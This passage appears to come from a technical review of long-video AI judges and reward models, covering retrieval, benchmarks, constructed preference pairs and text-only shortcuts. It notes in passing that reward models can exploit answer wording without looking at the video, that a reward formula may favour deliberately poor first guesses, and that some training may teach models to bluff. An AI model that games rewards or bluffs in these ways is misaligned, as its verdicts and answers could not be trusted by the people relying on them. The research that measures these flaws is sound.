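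Islam and Song argue that the filter doesn't favour any of the tested judges, because the two small filtering models are weaker and aren't among those judges. The filter could still put some judges at a disadvantage. One filtering model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, is from the same family as Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which scored 48.9% in the test. Gemma-4-E4B scored 44.3%, clearly below chance, as we'd expect if the filter kept pairs whose wording misleads small models. Gemma's score may understate how well it judges ordinary pairs.

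Comparing one judge under two conditions is safer because the pairs are the same, but the filter may still affect the result. The small models used the same prompt as the tested judges, and that prompt describes the frames as retrieved. If the small models did receive retrieved frames, the filter would have removed many pairs for which the search worked well, and retrieval might help more on unfiltered pairs.

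### When search starts to pay

Islam and Song measured the effect of length by giving three judges the same pairs with different amounts of surrounding footage. The smallest collection had only the two segments the question was about, roughly an hour in total. The others had 10, 24 and about 100 hours. With retrieval, accuracy fell from 73.6% at one hour to 67.5% at 100 hours for Qwen-3.7-Flash, from 63.9% to 59.5% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and from 62.9% to 59.7% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

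Gemma lost 13.7 points between the shortest and longest collections with evenly spaced frames, compared with 3.2 with retrieval. Since it ended at 49.2% with evenly spaced frames, it must have started at 62.9%, the same as with retrieval. So search helped Gemma only when the collection was longer than an hour.

This matters for a case like the electrician's, where the video is only an hour long. But the result doesn't show that search is useless at that length, because the search in this test kept 64 of the roughly 120 chunks in an hour, more than half the footage. With the same 128 frames, a narrower search could take 16 frames from each of the eight best chunks. The frames would then be about two seconds apart, close enough to show the breaker if its chunk ranked among the top eight.

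The test also shows that finding the right segments isn't enough. At one hour, both segments were already in the collection, and the three judges were still wrong on 26% to 37% of pairs.

### How often the search succeeds

Islam and Song also measured the search on its own. They scored each segment by averaging the similarity of its three best chunks to the question, then counted how often both needed segments ranked in the top ten out of about 288. The best embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, ranked both in the top ten for 37.9% of questions, compared with 0.11% for random choice. At least one of the two ranked in the top ten for 79.0% of questions, so the search often finds only half the evidence.

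The search worked best with vectors based on both frames and transcripts. With only one of the two, the same embedding model found both segments for at most 32.9% of questions. A different model that also accepts audio found both for 30.6% of questions with frames and a transcript, 26.2% with frames and audio, and 7.3% with audio alone. The benchmark excludes questions about music or tone of voice, which might have favoured audio.

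These figures don't measure how often the judge had the evidence. The ranking covers whole segments, but the judge receives individual chunks, and a segment can rank highly because of chunks that don't contain the deciding moment. Even with the right chunk, the judge may miss the evidence, because the chunk's vector comes from up to sixteen frames, about one every two seconds, and the judge gets only two frames. The search can rank the electrician's chunk highly because one of the sixteen frames shows the breaker, and then pass on two frames that don't show it.

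Reducing this mismatch would take little time or money. Once the vectors exist, finding the best chunks takes about 13 milliseconds on a modern graphics processor. Judging all 630 pairs with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite then took about 84,000 input tokens per pair and cost $9.11, or 1.4 cents per pair. At Gemini's default rate, 100 hours of video would be 36 million tokens, far more than any of the context windows described earlier.

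### Whether finding or judging is the bottleneck

Islam and Song argue that judges are held back mainly by failing to find the evidence. They cite the error analysis described earlier, in which the search missed the evidence in about 61% of the failures they inspected. They also cite tests in which they changed how the judge worked.

In those tests, removing either the frames or the transcript lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The frames were supposed to contain all the deciding evidence, so a loss of at most 7 points without them is consistent with the judge seldom receiving that evidence.

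Raising Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's reasoning setting from minimal to low increased its accuracy from 51.7% to 59.2%, but the high setting only brought it to 59.7%. Sharper frames also made little difference, and slightly lowered Gemma's accuracy, from 59.7% to 57.6%. Playing the audio at double speed raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 1.6 points and cut the cost by a quarter. Islam and Song take this as a sign that longer inputs are harder for the model to handle, although a difference of ten pairs out of 630 could easily be chance.

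These tests support the argument less than they appear to. If a judge has no frame of the decisive moment, sharper frames and longer reasoning can't help, so we'd expect small gains. But the tests don't show whether resolution or reasoning would matter once the search had succeeded. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the tests with frames they knew contained the evidence. The reasoning test also used one of the weaker hosted judges, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra reasoning.

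The comparison with people has a similar problem. The best judge scored 75.4% and the human annotators scored 93.0%, but the annotators didn't have to search 100 hours of video. Qwen-3.7-Plus had already picked out the key moments for each part of the question and each sentence of the answers, looking only in the two relevant segments. The annotators also saw the differences between the two answers highlighted. The 17.6-point gap therefore reflects the difficulty of finding the evidence as well as judging it.

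The human study is better as a check on the labels. Three people judged each of 152 pairs, and 93.0% of their individual judgments agreed with the benchmark. The majority judgment agreed with it on 147 pairs (96.7%). If the sample is typical, few labels are wrong. But Qwen-3.7-Plus both verified the items during construction and chose the moments, so it could have made the same error twice, and the annotators might not have noticed.

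Islam and Song point out that the benchmark may also be biased because Gemini 3 Flash wrote every question and answer. Two of the top five judges are also Gemini models, and they may score higher because its style or its standard for a serious error is similar to theirs. In the benchmark's favour, the scores of seven judges correlate at 0.96 with their scores on LVBench, a test of long-video understanding with human-written questions. But strong models tend to do well on most tests, so a high correlation among seven models doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini models.

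### Searching by the question or by the disputed claim

The search in this benchmark uses only the question, but a judge has to choose between two answers, and the question may not mention what they disagree about. In one documentary pair, the deciding evidence was an on-screen label reading "spiny dogfish". The search found the right segment, but none of the 128 frames showed the label. The four strongest judges all chose the worse answer, relying on a transcript that named a different species elsewhere. Because the question didn't name things, it couldn't lead the search to the label, but the answers might have.

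Similarity to the question can mislead in ordinary cases too. *ReAgent-V* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a person washed their hands before or after putting down a cup. Many frames match the question simply because they show a person, even if they come from irrelevant moments. *ReAgent-V* therefore multiplies each frame's similarity to the question by a measure of how varied its pixels are, which favours frames with more visual information. This can remove blank or repetitive frames, but a busy frame doesn't necessarily help determine which action came first.

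*Divide, then Ground* (2025) also criticises methods that match surface features. It instead uses a vision-language model to rate each frame, partly on whether neighbouring frames are likely to hold something useful. That would help with the electrician's video, where a frame of her hand reaching towards the panel suggests that the next few seconds matter. But the model has to process many frames to rate them, which undoes much of the reduction in computation from searching.

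A search based on the answers could start by finding where they differ. In the socket repair, both answers mention the wall plate and the new socket, and they disagree only about the breaker. The software could search for "she flips a breaker" and "she removes the wall plate", then give the judge both clips and their timestamps.

Searching for every claim would give the judge many frames to process. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators split answers into single facts and found an average of 25.6 per answer. Two answers of that length would need about 51 searches. At 13 milliseconds each, the searches would take less than a second, but if each returned two chunks with two frames per chunk, the judge would get more than 200 frames. Comparing the answers first reduces the number of searches if the answers share most of their content. They do in Islam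 and Song's benchmark, where the wrong answers are rewritten versions of the correct one, but answers overlap less when two models write them independently.

Searching by claims also has a risk that searching by the question avoids. A search always returns the closest matches, even if nothing in the video fits the claim. If the wrong answer says she tested the socket with a multimeter, the search might return a clip from another repair where somebody uses one. Something similar happened in one of Islam and Song's pairs, when narration about Rotterdam ranked above the footage of the tower in question and misled GPT-5.6-Terra. Searching for only one answer's claims would be worse, because it would give the judge material that resembles that answer and nothing to compare it with.

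As with sparse frames, finding nothing is only weak evidence that an event didn't happen, unless the search rarely misses events of that kind.

In Islam and Song's study, the human annotators had moments that Qwen-3.7-Plus found by searching for footage relevant to each answer's sentences, while the judges had only moments found by searching with the question. Giving the judges the same moments as the annotators would show how much of the gap comes from the search. Searching the full 100 hours by each answer's sentences would show whether this method works without knowing the right segments beforehand.

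### A judge that asks for more frames

Retrieval is usually a single step, so a judge can't get more evidence when what it has is incomplete. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that can retrieve more frames. The model judges generated video rather than answers about existing footage, but the same mechanism could be used for either.

The model starts with eight evenly spaced frames and the video's total frame count. After examining the frames, it writes a short summary, a provisional verdict and its confidence. It can then request particular frames, revise its verdict, and repeat this until it reaches a final choice.

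Frames take up most of the model's input, at about 500 tokens each, so the model drops the requested frames after a set number of rounds and keeps only its written summaries. The total is approximately

    tokens ≈ (N_in + p · N_ex) · V

where N_in is the number of starting frames, N_ex the number of frames per request, p the number of rounds that stay in memory, and V the tokens per frame. With eight starting frames, four per request and two rounds in memory, the model would hold sixteen frames, or 8,000 tokens, however many requests it makes. The cost is that older evidence survives only as text. If a summary leaves out a detail that matters later, the model has to request the frame again.

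Wang and colleagues compared the model with UnifiedReward-Think, a reward model of the same size that writes out its reasoning but can't request frames. The table gives pairwise accuracy without ties on three tests and on the longest tenth of the videos in each.

| Test | UnifiedReward-Think, all | VR-Thinker, all | UnifiedReward-Think, longest | VR-Thinker, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 80.4% | 82.3% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
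| VideoGen-RewardBench | 79.1% | 80.5% | 76.7% | 79.6% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 71.9% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 74.8% |

VR-Thinker's lead grew on the longest videos in all three tests, as we'd expect if requesting frames makes up for sparse sampling. But VR-Thinker and the model it was compared with had different training data, so the overall lead could have other causes. A better-controlled test replaced the frames VR-Thinker requested with random ones from the same video. Accuracy clearly fell, so it mattered which frames the model saw, not just how many.

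The longer clips in VideoGen-RewardBench have only about 173 frames, or a few seconds of footage. Eight frames give the model an overview of such a clip, so it can guess which frame numbers would fill the gaps. If the video were 100 hours long, it would have almost no basis for deciding which frames to request. A judge at that scale would first need an index to search or rough summaries to browse.

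Zhou and colleagues come closer to the right task, because their critic model evaluates text answers about existing videos. If the critic rejects an answer, it writes follow-up questions and selects further analysis tools. But it applies those tools to the frames already selected for the original question, so it can't recover a moment that the selection missed. They also use the critic's scores to choose training data, keeping questions that score below 5 out of 10 because they consider them more challenging. Some of these questions may have scored low only because the selected frames lacked the evidence.

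Google's agentic mode lets a model go back to the video. According to Doshi and Lučić, the model also chooses between frames, audio and the transcript, and it can resample a short interval at a higher frame rate. A judge would need that resampling for the two seconds at the breaker.

Islam and Song tried this mode with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite as the judge, using only the two relevant segments. It scored 65.9%, versus 63.9% with fixed frames. The difference is about 13 pairs out of 630, so it may be due to chance. Letting a fairly weak judge choose its own evidence brought little improvement here, even with only an hour of video to search. This result doesn't show how Gemini-3.7-Flash, which also supports the mode and was far more accurate with fixed frames, would have done.

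The mode's clearest benefit so far is that it uses fewer tokens. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) reports that on the long-video test mentioned earlier, the mode used 47,700 tokens per query, about an eighth of the number at a fixed frame rate, while accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 88.5%. Those figures are for answering questions, but if judging is similar, a developer could get verdicts of about the same quality with far fewer tokens.

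### Training a model to search well

Most recent work on search trains or directs models that answer questions rather than judge answers. *VideoSeek* (2026) gives a model tools to get an overview of the video, skim one part quickly and look closely at a short interval. The model uses them until it decides it has enough evidence or reaches the turn limit. In *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026), the simple baseline that a trained searcher should beat is a single search for the 64 frames most similar to the question.

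Rewarding only the final answer may not teach a model to search. In *REVISOR* (2025), a model chooses segments to review before it answers. When its only reward was for a correct final answer, training made it worse on long videos than the model it started from. That reward gave too little credit for well-chosen segments when the answer was wrong, and penalized badly chosen ones too little when the answer was right. *REVISOR* adds a second reward, which the model earns if it can answer correctly from the chosen segments alone.

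The problem should be worse for a judge because it has only two options. Guessing gives the right verdict half the time, and each lucky verdict also rewards whichever clips the judge requested. The second reward from *REVISOR* would also help less, because a judge shown irrelevant clips can often still pick the better answer if the wording reveals it. A developer could instead reward the clips for how much they improve the verdict compared with having no clips.

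Wang and colleagues use a reward somewhat like this. VR-Thinker earns extra credit when its verdict becomes more accurate from one round to the next, and removing that credit lowered its accuracy. But the published formula adds up the changes over all rounds, so the intermediate steps cancel out and only the first and last verdicts count:

    extra credit = k · (final accuracy − first accuracy)

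Here k sets the size of the bonus. A model gets the full bonus for correcting a wrong first verdict but none for being right from the start. Training could therefore encourage poor first guesses, which would make the model's provisional verdicts and confidence an unreliable guide to when it should stop. Wang and colleagues also add a reward for requesting frames at all, because the model otherwise tends to fall back on reasoning in text.

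Any judge that searches a video can stop too early. A judge that assumes electricians cut the power may reach high confidence after its first eight frames and never search for the breaker. The models that Feng and colleagues tested often gave an order of events when their frames were relevant but didn't establish it, and a judge that did the same would end its search too soon. A fixed rule could help, such as requiring the judge to load at least one clip for each disputed claim before it gives a verdict. The rule would add computation for easy pairs, and the judge could still misread the clip.

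## The case for preference pairs whose better answer is known in advance

A developer can make a preference pair about the hour-long video of the socket repair without a judge that can find the breaker. She has a model answer a question from a clip of the eleventh minute, has the same model answer it again from footage without that minute, and marks the first answer as better. The label comes from how she produced the answers, so no model has to check them against the whole video.

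Wei and colleagues' answer keys and the errors in Islam and Song's benchmark also determined in advance which answer was better. *LeanPO* (2025) builds pairs from captions and answers that people had written for existing video datasets. This approach is cheap, but it relies on assumptions about which answer is better.

### Answers from a good clip and a poor one

Temporal preference optimization (TPO) produces the deliberately worse answers mentioned earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding*, describe a localized variant for questions about one part of a video:

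1. Software picks a short segment and takes a few frames from it. An image model captions each frame.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads the captions and writes questions that a general idea of the video shouldn't be enough to answer.
3. The video model in training answers a question from the segment alone. This becomes the preferred answer.
4. The same model answers from the rest of the video, without the segment. This becomes the rejected answer.
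5. GPT-4o-mini compares both answers with the captions. It removes pairs in which the preferred answer is wrong or the rejected one is at least as good.
6. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs, with the video as a whole as its input.

The comprehensive variant is for questions that draw on several parts of a video. The model answers once from up to 32 frames spread over the whole video, and once after software has removed some of the video's segments.

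Missing frames make a judge's labels unreliable, but in these pairs they determine which answer is labeled worse. The rejected answer contains the kind of mistake a model makes when it overlooks the relevant part of a long video. Training on these pairs with the whole video should teach the model to answer as if it had found the right clip.

Li and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss:

    L = L_DPO − α · E[ log π_θ(y_w | x, V) ]

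DPO only widens the gap in probability between the two answers, and it can do that while both become less likely. The added term directly raises the probability of the preferred answer y_w, with a weight α of 0.5 or 1 depending on the model, so it also reinforces any mistake in y_w.

They trained two models on 10,000 pairs each, which took about four hours on eight graphics processors. The table gives accuracy in percent on three tests that include long videos, with Video-MME scored without subtitles.

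| Model | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA-7B | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| LongVA, fine-tuned on the preferred answers only | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| LongVA, DPO on LLaVA-Hound's pairs | 52.8 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| LongVA, TPO | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 58.2 | 70.8 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-Video, TPO | 60.1 | 71.1 | 65.6 |

On LongVideoBench and Video-MME, about half of LongVA's gain came from the preferred answers alone and the other half from the contrast with worse answers. On MLVU, nearly all of the gain required the contrast. But the MLVU result is odd, because training on only localized pairs gave 58.7% and training on only comprehensive pairs gave 58.5%, both slightly below LongVA before this training, while an even mixture gave 61.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pairs complement each other. Repeated training runs would show how much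 of the mixture's advantage was due to chance.

A test with different numbers of frames gives more direct support. LongVA's accuracy on MLVU fell when its input grew from 64 to 128 frames, while the version trained with TPO kept improving. TPO seems to have made the model better at finding relevant information in a long input.

### A pair with the wrong answer on top

The answer assumed to be better may not be. Suppose software picks a two-minute segment of the socket repair that includes the eleventh minute, and the captioner gets eight frames from it, fifteen seconds apart. There is only a 13% chance that one of them shows the two seconds at the breaker. One caption says a woman stands at an open grey panel, and GPT-4o-mini generates a question about what she does there.

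The video model then gets 32 frames from the segment, one every 3.75 seconds, so there is a 53% chance that a frame shows her flipping the breaker. If none does, the model might answer, "She inspects the panel and closes it without touching anything." Given the rest of the video, where she handles bare wires, the same model might guess, "She switches off the power." The guess is right, but the method marks it as rejected. The captions contradict neither answer, so the filter has no clear reason to remove the pair, and training then makes the false answer more likely and the true one less likely.

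How often this happens depends on how accurate the model is with each view. Let a be its accuracy with the good clip and b its accuracy with the poor one, and assume that its errors with the two are independent:

    correctly ordered pairs = a · (1 − b)
    reversed pairs          = b · (1 − a)

At the *KFS-Bench* rates described earlier, 73.2% for a and 53.8% for b, about 34 of 100 unfiltered pairs would have the intended order, 14 would be reversed, 39 would contain two right answers, and 12 would contain two wrong ones. Among pairs with exactly one right answer, 30% would have the wrong label. The pairs with two right answers would mostly teach the model to prefer certain wording or detail.

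This estimate is probably pessimistic for TPO. *KFS-Bench* uses multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess than open-ended ones. If b were 20%, only 8% of the pairs with one right answer would be reversed. A model also tends to fail on the same hard questions whichever clip it gets, which further reduces the number of reversed pairs. The method therefore depends heavily on questions that the model can't answer from the poor clip.

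Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models*, object that answers from degraded video can be as good as the preferred ones, or better. They add that filtering raises costs and still can't guarantee quality. TPO's filter, GPT-4o-mini, also judges from a partial view, because it receives only captions of a few frames. Its task is easier than a normal judge's, since it only has to catch pairs where the supposedly worse answer isn't worse, and the questions come from the same captions. But it can't catch those pairs when the evidence is missing from the captions.

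Training on a correctly ordered pair can still reinforce a mistake. One example from Li and colleagues uses a pyramid diagram of French wine categories, with AOC, the strictest, at the top. The preferred answer, which they present as accurate, says that each level is a subset of the one above it. This is false, because it would make every basic table wine an AOC wine. The answer may well name the four levels correctly, but training on the pair also makes the false explanation more likely.

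### Errors planted on purpose

In *VideoPASTA*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) leave less to chance by telling the model which kinds of error to make. For each of 3,000 videos, the vision-language model InternVL2.5-38B wrote ten questions, along with instructions for answering them badly. The model in training then wrote one good answer and three bad ones to each question. The first bad answer contains a spatial error, such as describing a half-hidden object as fully visible. The second gets the timing of events wrong, such as treating successive steps as simultaneous. The third fails to connect distant frames, such as calling a car "new" when the video had already shown it from another angle.

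The bad answers also came from a sparser view of the video. Of the settings compared, sampling the video at a ratio of 32 to 1 for good and bad answers worked best. The paper sometimes describes these figures as frames per second, but it also limits every video to 32 frames.

This produced 90,000 possible pairs, which the language model Qwen2.5-32B checked. For one of the four models that Kulkarni and Fazli trained, only 7,020 pairs (7.8%) passed, even though the pairs were generated with explicit instructions to make mistakes. They used the same number of pairs for the other three models.

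The check has a large gap because Qwen2.5-32B, the model that runs it, processes only text. The prompt instructs it to confirm that the good answer accurately reflects the video, but it can detect only whether two answers contradict each other, not which one is true. If the good answer is that there are three boats, the bad one is that there are none, and the video shows two, the pair can pass. Kulkarni and Fazli also had GPT-4o audit 200 sets of answers. It found the intended type of error in 96.1% of the spatial cases, 92.4% of the temporal ones and 88.3% of those across frames. These figures don't show that the good answers are correct.

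Kulkarni and Fazli trained each model on their own preference pairs, on TPO's, and on LLaVA-Hound's. ChatGPT had labelled the LLaVA-Hound pairs from captions. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, first on LongVideoBench and then on Video-MME.

| Starting model | VideoPASTA | TPO | LLaVA-Hound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | +3.1 / +3.1 | +1.7 / +1.3 | −2.3 / −1.6 |
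| LLaVA-OneVision | +2.2 / +1.9 | +1.2 / +1.0 | −1.5 / −1.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | +3.8 / +4.1 | +5.2 / +2.1 | +1.4 / −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.8 / +1.9 | −1.5 / +2.0 | −4.4 / +1.0 |

Across seven benchmarks and four models, VideoPASTA raised all 28 scores, TPO raised 23 and LLaVA-Hound's pairs raised 5. These results favour constructed pairs over judged ones, but the comparison is imperfect. LLaVA-Hound's pairs contain answers from an older model, while VideoPASTA's come from the model in training. VideoPASTA's researchers also ran the competing methods themselves.

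Much of VideoPASTA's benefit seems to depend on the larger model that writes the questions. When the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 wrote its own questions as well as its answers, its gain on Video-MME shrank from 4.1 points to 0.6.

The second test varied the frames used to write the bad answers. When Qwen2.5-VL wrote both good and bad answers from 32 frames, training raised its Video-MME score only from 62.2% to 62.4%, compared with 64.1% when the bad answers came from the sparser view. Telling the model to make mistakes did little by itself. Like TPO, VideoPASTA seems to need bad answers from a model that was shown too little of the video.

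### Traces in the wording

A model might learn to recognise planted errors without looking at the video. VideoPASTA's instructions for temporal errors suggest claiming that all actions occur at once. If the bad answers contain "simultaneously" much more often than the good ones, the model can lower its loss by avoiding the word. It would then be wrong about a cook who stirs two pots at the same time.

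TPO can leave traces too, even though nobody tells the model to make a mistake. In the two examples Li and colleagues print in full, the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one. We expect this especially in the comprehensive variant, because a model that sees less of an exercise routine has fewer exercises to list. Training on such pairs could simply teach a model to write longer answers.

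During VideoPASTA's training, the share of pairs in which Qwen2.5-VL favoured the good answer levelled off at 70% to 75%. If a telltale word had revealed the good answer in every pair, the share should have come close to 100%. But the share would also be 75% if half the pairs contained such a word and the model guessed at random on the rest.

Results on unanswerable questions are more reassuring. Kulkarni and Fazli had GPT-4o write questions that the videos couldn't answer. Qwen2.5-VL, the starting model, declined to answer 35.2% of those about time, compared with 48.2% for the TPO model and 49.7% for VideoPASTA. TPO's training could have taught the model to bluff more, because a model without the relevant segment may honestly reply that the video doesn't show the answer, and TPO marks that reply as rejected. Both trained models still failed to decline about half the time.

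Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, remove the difference in wording by using the same answer twice and changing the video:

    L = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y | x, V) / π_ref(y | x, V) )
              − β log( π_θ(y | x, V′) / π_ref(y | x, V′) ) )

V is the original video and V′ is an altered version, for instance one with its frames in reverse order. Training makes answer y more likely given V than given V′. Since y is the same in both cases, its wording can't indicate which video is the right one.

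The difficulty is then choosing a V′ that makes the original answer false. Reversing the socket-repair video makes "she flips the breaker first" false, but "the panel is grey" stays true. Training on the second answer would teach the model to doubt a correct description. Ding and colleagues tested this with two sets of 3,000 examples. One contained only questions about time, which GPT-4o had selected, and the other was a random mixture. Training with shuffled frames on the time questions reduced hallucinations without hurting general performance. With the random mixture, general performance fell and training became less stable.

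The altered video also has to be similar enough to the original for the model to learn something from the comparison. When V′ came from an unrelated video, the model could tell the two apart too easily. Another clip from the same video worked better. It raised hallucination test results by 3.5 points but lowered general performance by 1.1. *VistaDPO* (2025) likewise reports that changing the order of frames is more informative than using a random video or blacking out the picture.

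Ding and colleagues therefore create several altered clips for each question and give the most weight to the one that changes the model's output most. This avoids many clips that still support the answer, but it depends on the model detecting the change. If the model fails to detect the breaker in the original, removing it will hardly affect the output, so the method may give little weight to the clip that would have been most useful for training.

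Zeng and colleagues leave the video unchanged and alter a preferred answer one event at a time, changing either the event's timing or its description. They know exactly what is wrong with each altered answer, which shares most of its wording with the original. *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to generate 15,000 pairs about the timing and relations of events. With both methods, the reliability of the label depends on the accuracy of the preferred answer.

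### Rewards from an answer key

If a question has a short answer that software can check, developers don't need a judge or a preference pair. *Find, Fix, Reason* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The policy writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program extracts the answer and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The policy then learns from these rewards through GRPO, the method that Wei and colleagues used for one of their judges. The same check works for numerical answers, such as how many screws she removes. If the key is correct, the reward is correct regardless of the video's length.

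*ARC-Hunyuan-Video-7B* (2025) used this kind of reward on 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 35,000 tasks that involved finding when something happens. Pilot experiments suggested that such training helps a model learn less clear-cut tasks afterwards. For open-ended answers, summaries and chapter descriptions, the developers instead fine-tuned the model on 25,000 human-annotated examples.

An answer key doesn't show how the policy reached its answer, so training also reinforces the reasoning behind lucky guesses, as training on Wei and colleagues' pairs can. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* gives an example in which a model rewarded only for matching the correct answer retrieved one relevant clip and then invented its answer. A version trained with a stricter reward kept searching and answered correctly. This is only one example, and the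 stricter reward lowered performance with one of the three training algorithms tested.

*See More, Think Deeper* (2026) adds a "verification" reward, which penalises a policy for changing a correct draft answer into a wrong one. But this reward is calculated only from the draft, the final answer and the answer key, so it can't check whether the video supports the reasoning. T-GRPO, a method listed in the survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (2025), adds a bonus when the policy succeeds more often with frames in order than with shuffled frames. Like TPO, it gets a training signal from a deliberately degraded view of the video. The bonus makes it harder to earn reward by guessing, at least on questions where frame order matters.

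Answer keys are also useful only if there are enough suitable questions. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026) reports that rewarding correct options gave no reproducible gain on new questions. It attributes this to the model having already seen nearly all the relevant questions in earlier training, which left only about 25 unseen videos. The model could earn rewards by remembering the answers.

Open-ended answers are the main limit. *VideoKR* (2026) requires an exact match on multiple-choice questions but scores open-ended answers with ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap with a reference. Suppose the reference is "She cuts the power and then opens the plate." The answer "She opens the plate and then cuts the power" uses the same words, so it scores a perfect 1 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. It scores 0.56 on the version based on the longest shared sequence of words.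 "The breaker went off first" has the order right but scores 0.14 on both.

A language model could recognise that the third sentence agrees with the reference and the second doesn't. But as with reference captions, without the footage it couldn't check a detail that the reference omits, such as whether she tested the socket afterwards.

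## Whether judges use the video or only the wording of the answers

Better captions, more frames and more accurate search improve a judge's verdicts only if those verdicts depend on what it sees of the video. For example, a judge might prefer an answer that says an electrician cut the power only because that answer sounds more careful. Adding the frame that shows her hand on the breaker would then not affect its choice, and it would choose the same answer for a video in which she worked on a live circuit.

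Researchers disagree about how often judges rely only on the wording of the answers. Islam and Song argue that a judge could score well on earlier video benchmarks without using any frames. They screened their own benchmark with text-only models, yet the best judge on it scored 71.0% with frames about 47 minutes apart. But LLaVA-Critic-72B judged 52.0% of VideoRewardBench's pairs correctly with one frame and 63.0% with 64, so at least some judges use some of the video.

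### Reward models that barely need the picture

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from still images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets of preference pairs about pictures. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated the answers. In POVID, the bad answers were good ones with hallucinations inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. Each reward model started from InternVL2-8B, scored each answer separately and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

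The researchers then trained a second set of reward models without the pictures. The table shows each model's accuracy on test pairs from the same collection as its training data.

| Pictures in training | Pictures in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | 91.4% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% |

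Reward models trained and tested without pictures scored only 1.2 points lower on average. Models trained with pictures lost 2.8 points when the researchers removed the pictures for testing, so most of what they had learned was also about the text.

Such a model can score very well on the data it trained on and much worse on other data. When the researchers tested each full model on the two collections it hadn't trained on, average accuracy dropped from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID fell from a perfect score to 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. The sizes of the collections didn't explain the differences between them, since a model trained on 3,000 of VLFeedback's questions scored 78.8% on the other two collections and one trained on all 79,000 scored 79.3%.

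Length is an obvious cue for a model that ignores the picture. The better answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V's pairs but only 31.5% of POVID's, so a model that learns from POVID to prefer shorter answers will usually be wrong on RLHF-V. But when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs by length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. They found a subtler cue in POVID, whose inserted errors often add details that the question didn't ask about. A model can learn to reject answers with such details, whether or not they are true. After small changes to the wording of one pair, both the full model and the text-only model chose the wrong answer.

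A model that examined every picture closely could still do worse on unfamiliar data, because the three collections also differ in who decided which answer was better. It could, for example, have learned GPT-4V's preferences instead of people's. Li and colleagues therefore split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model judged correctly and pairs that it got wrong, then compared the full model's accuracy on the two parts. The full model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, with gaps from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data.

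This gap probably overstates the reliance on text. Both models will tend to be marked wrong on a mislabeled pair, even if the full model used the picture correctly, and some pairs are hard for any model. But label errors and hard pairs alone are unlikely to produce an average gap of almost 40 points.

### Training on the pairs where the text misleads

Li and colleagues used the text-only model's failures to improve the full model. They train both at the same time, from the same starting weights, and give each pair a weight:

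    w = L_text / (L_text + L_full)

L_text is the text-only model's loss on the pair, and L_full is the loss of the full model, which also receives the picture. The researchers train the full model on the weighted loss w · L_full instead of L_full. They treat w as a fixed number at each step, so training can't reduce the loss by changing the weight. After training, they discard the text-only model, so the reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

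Suppose the full model gives both answers the same score, so its loss is 0.69. If the text-only model scores the right answer 2 points higher, its loss is 0.13 and the pair gets a weight of 0.16. If it scores the wrong answer 2 points higher, its loss is 2.13 and the pair gets a weight of 0.76. A pair whose wording points to the wrong answer therefore counts almost five times as much in the full model's training.

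This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. Giving the ordinary reward models more detailed pictures helped much less, and doubling the maximum number of image sections from six to twelve barely reduced the gap between the two parts of the test sets.

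The weighting also helped the reward models choose better answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, a reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. On MM-Vet, a general test of questions about pictures, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without any selection. Using an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V to pick the answers lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Reweighting improved the scores for all nine combinations of training data and test, although some of the gains were tiny.

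All these figures are for images, so they don't show how much of a video judge's accuracy comes from text, but there are reasons to expect a similar problem. Wei and colleagues built VideoDRM with the same loss and the same kind of score output, and also left the vision encoder unchanged. A video judge may also rely on wording because its frames often lack the evidence needed to choose between the answers. Wei and colleagues limited the difference in length between the two answers in their benchmark to 25%, but the POVID results suggest that other cues in the wording could remain.

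Reweighting would probably work less well on video. If the full model isn't shown the frame that decides between two answers, it does about as badly as the text-only model, so the pair gets a weight of about one half. That is more than the 0.16 in the example, even though the full model can learn only from the pair's wording. Before reweighting, a developer would have to find the missing frames or drop the pair.

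### Video judges that rate nearly everything a four

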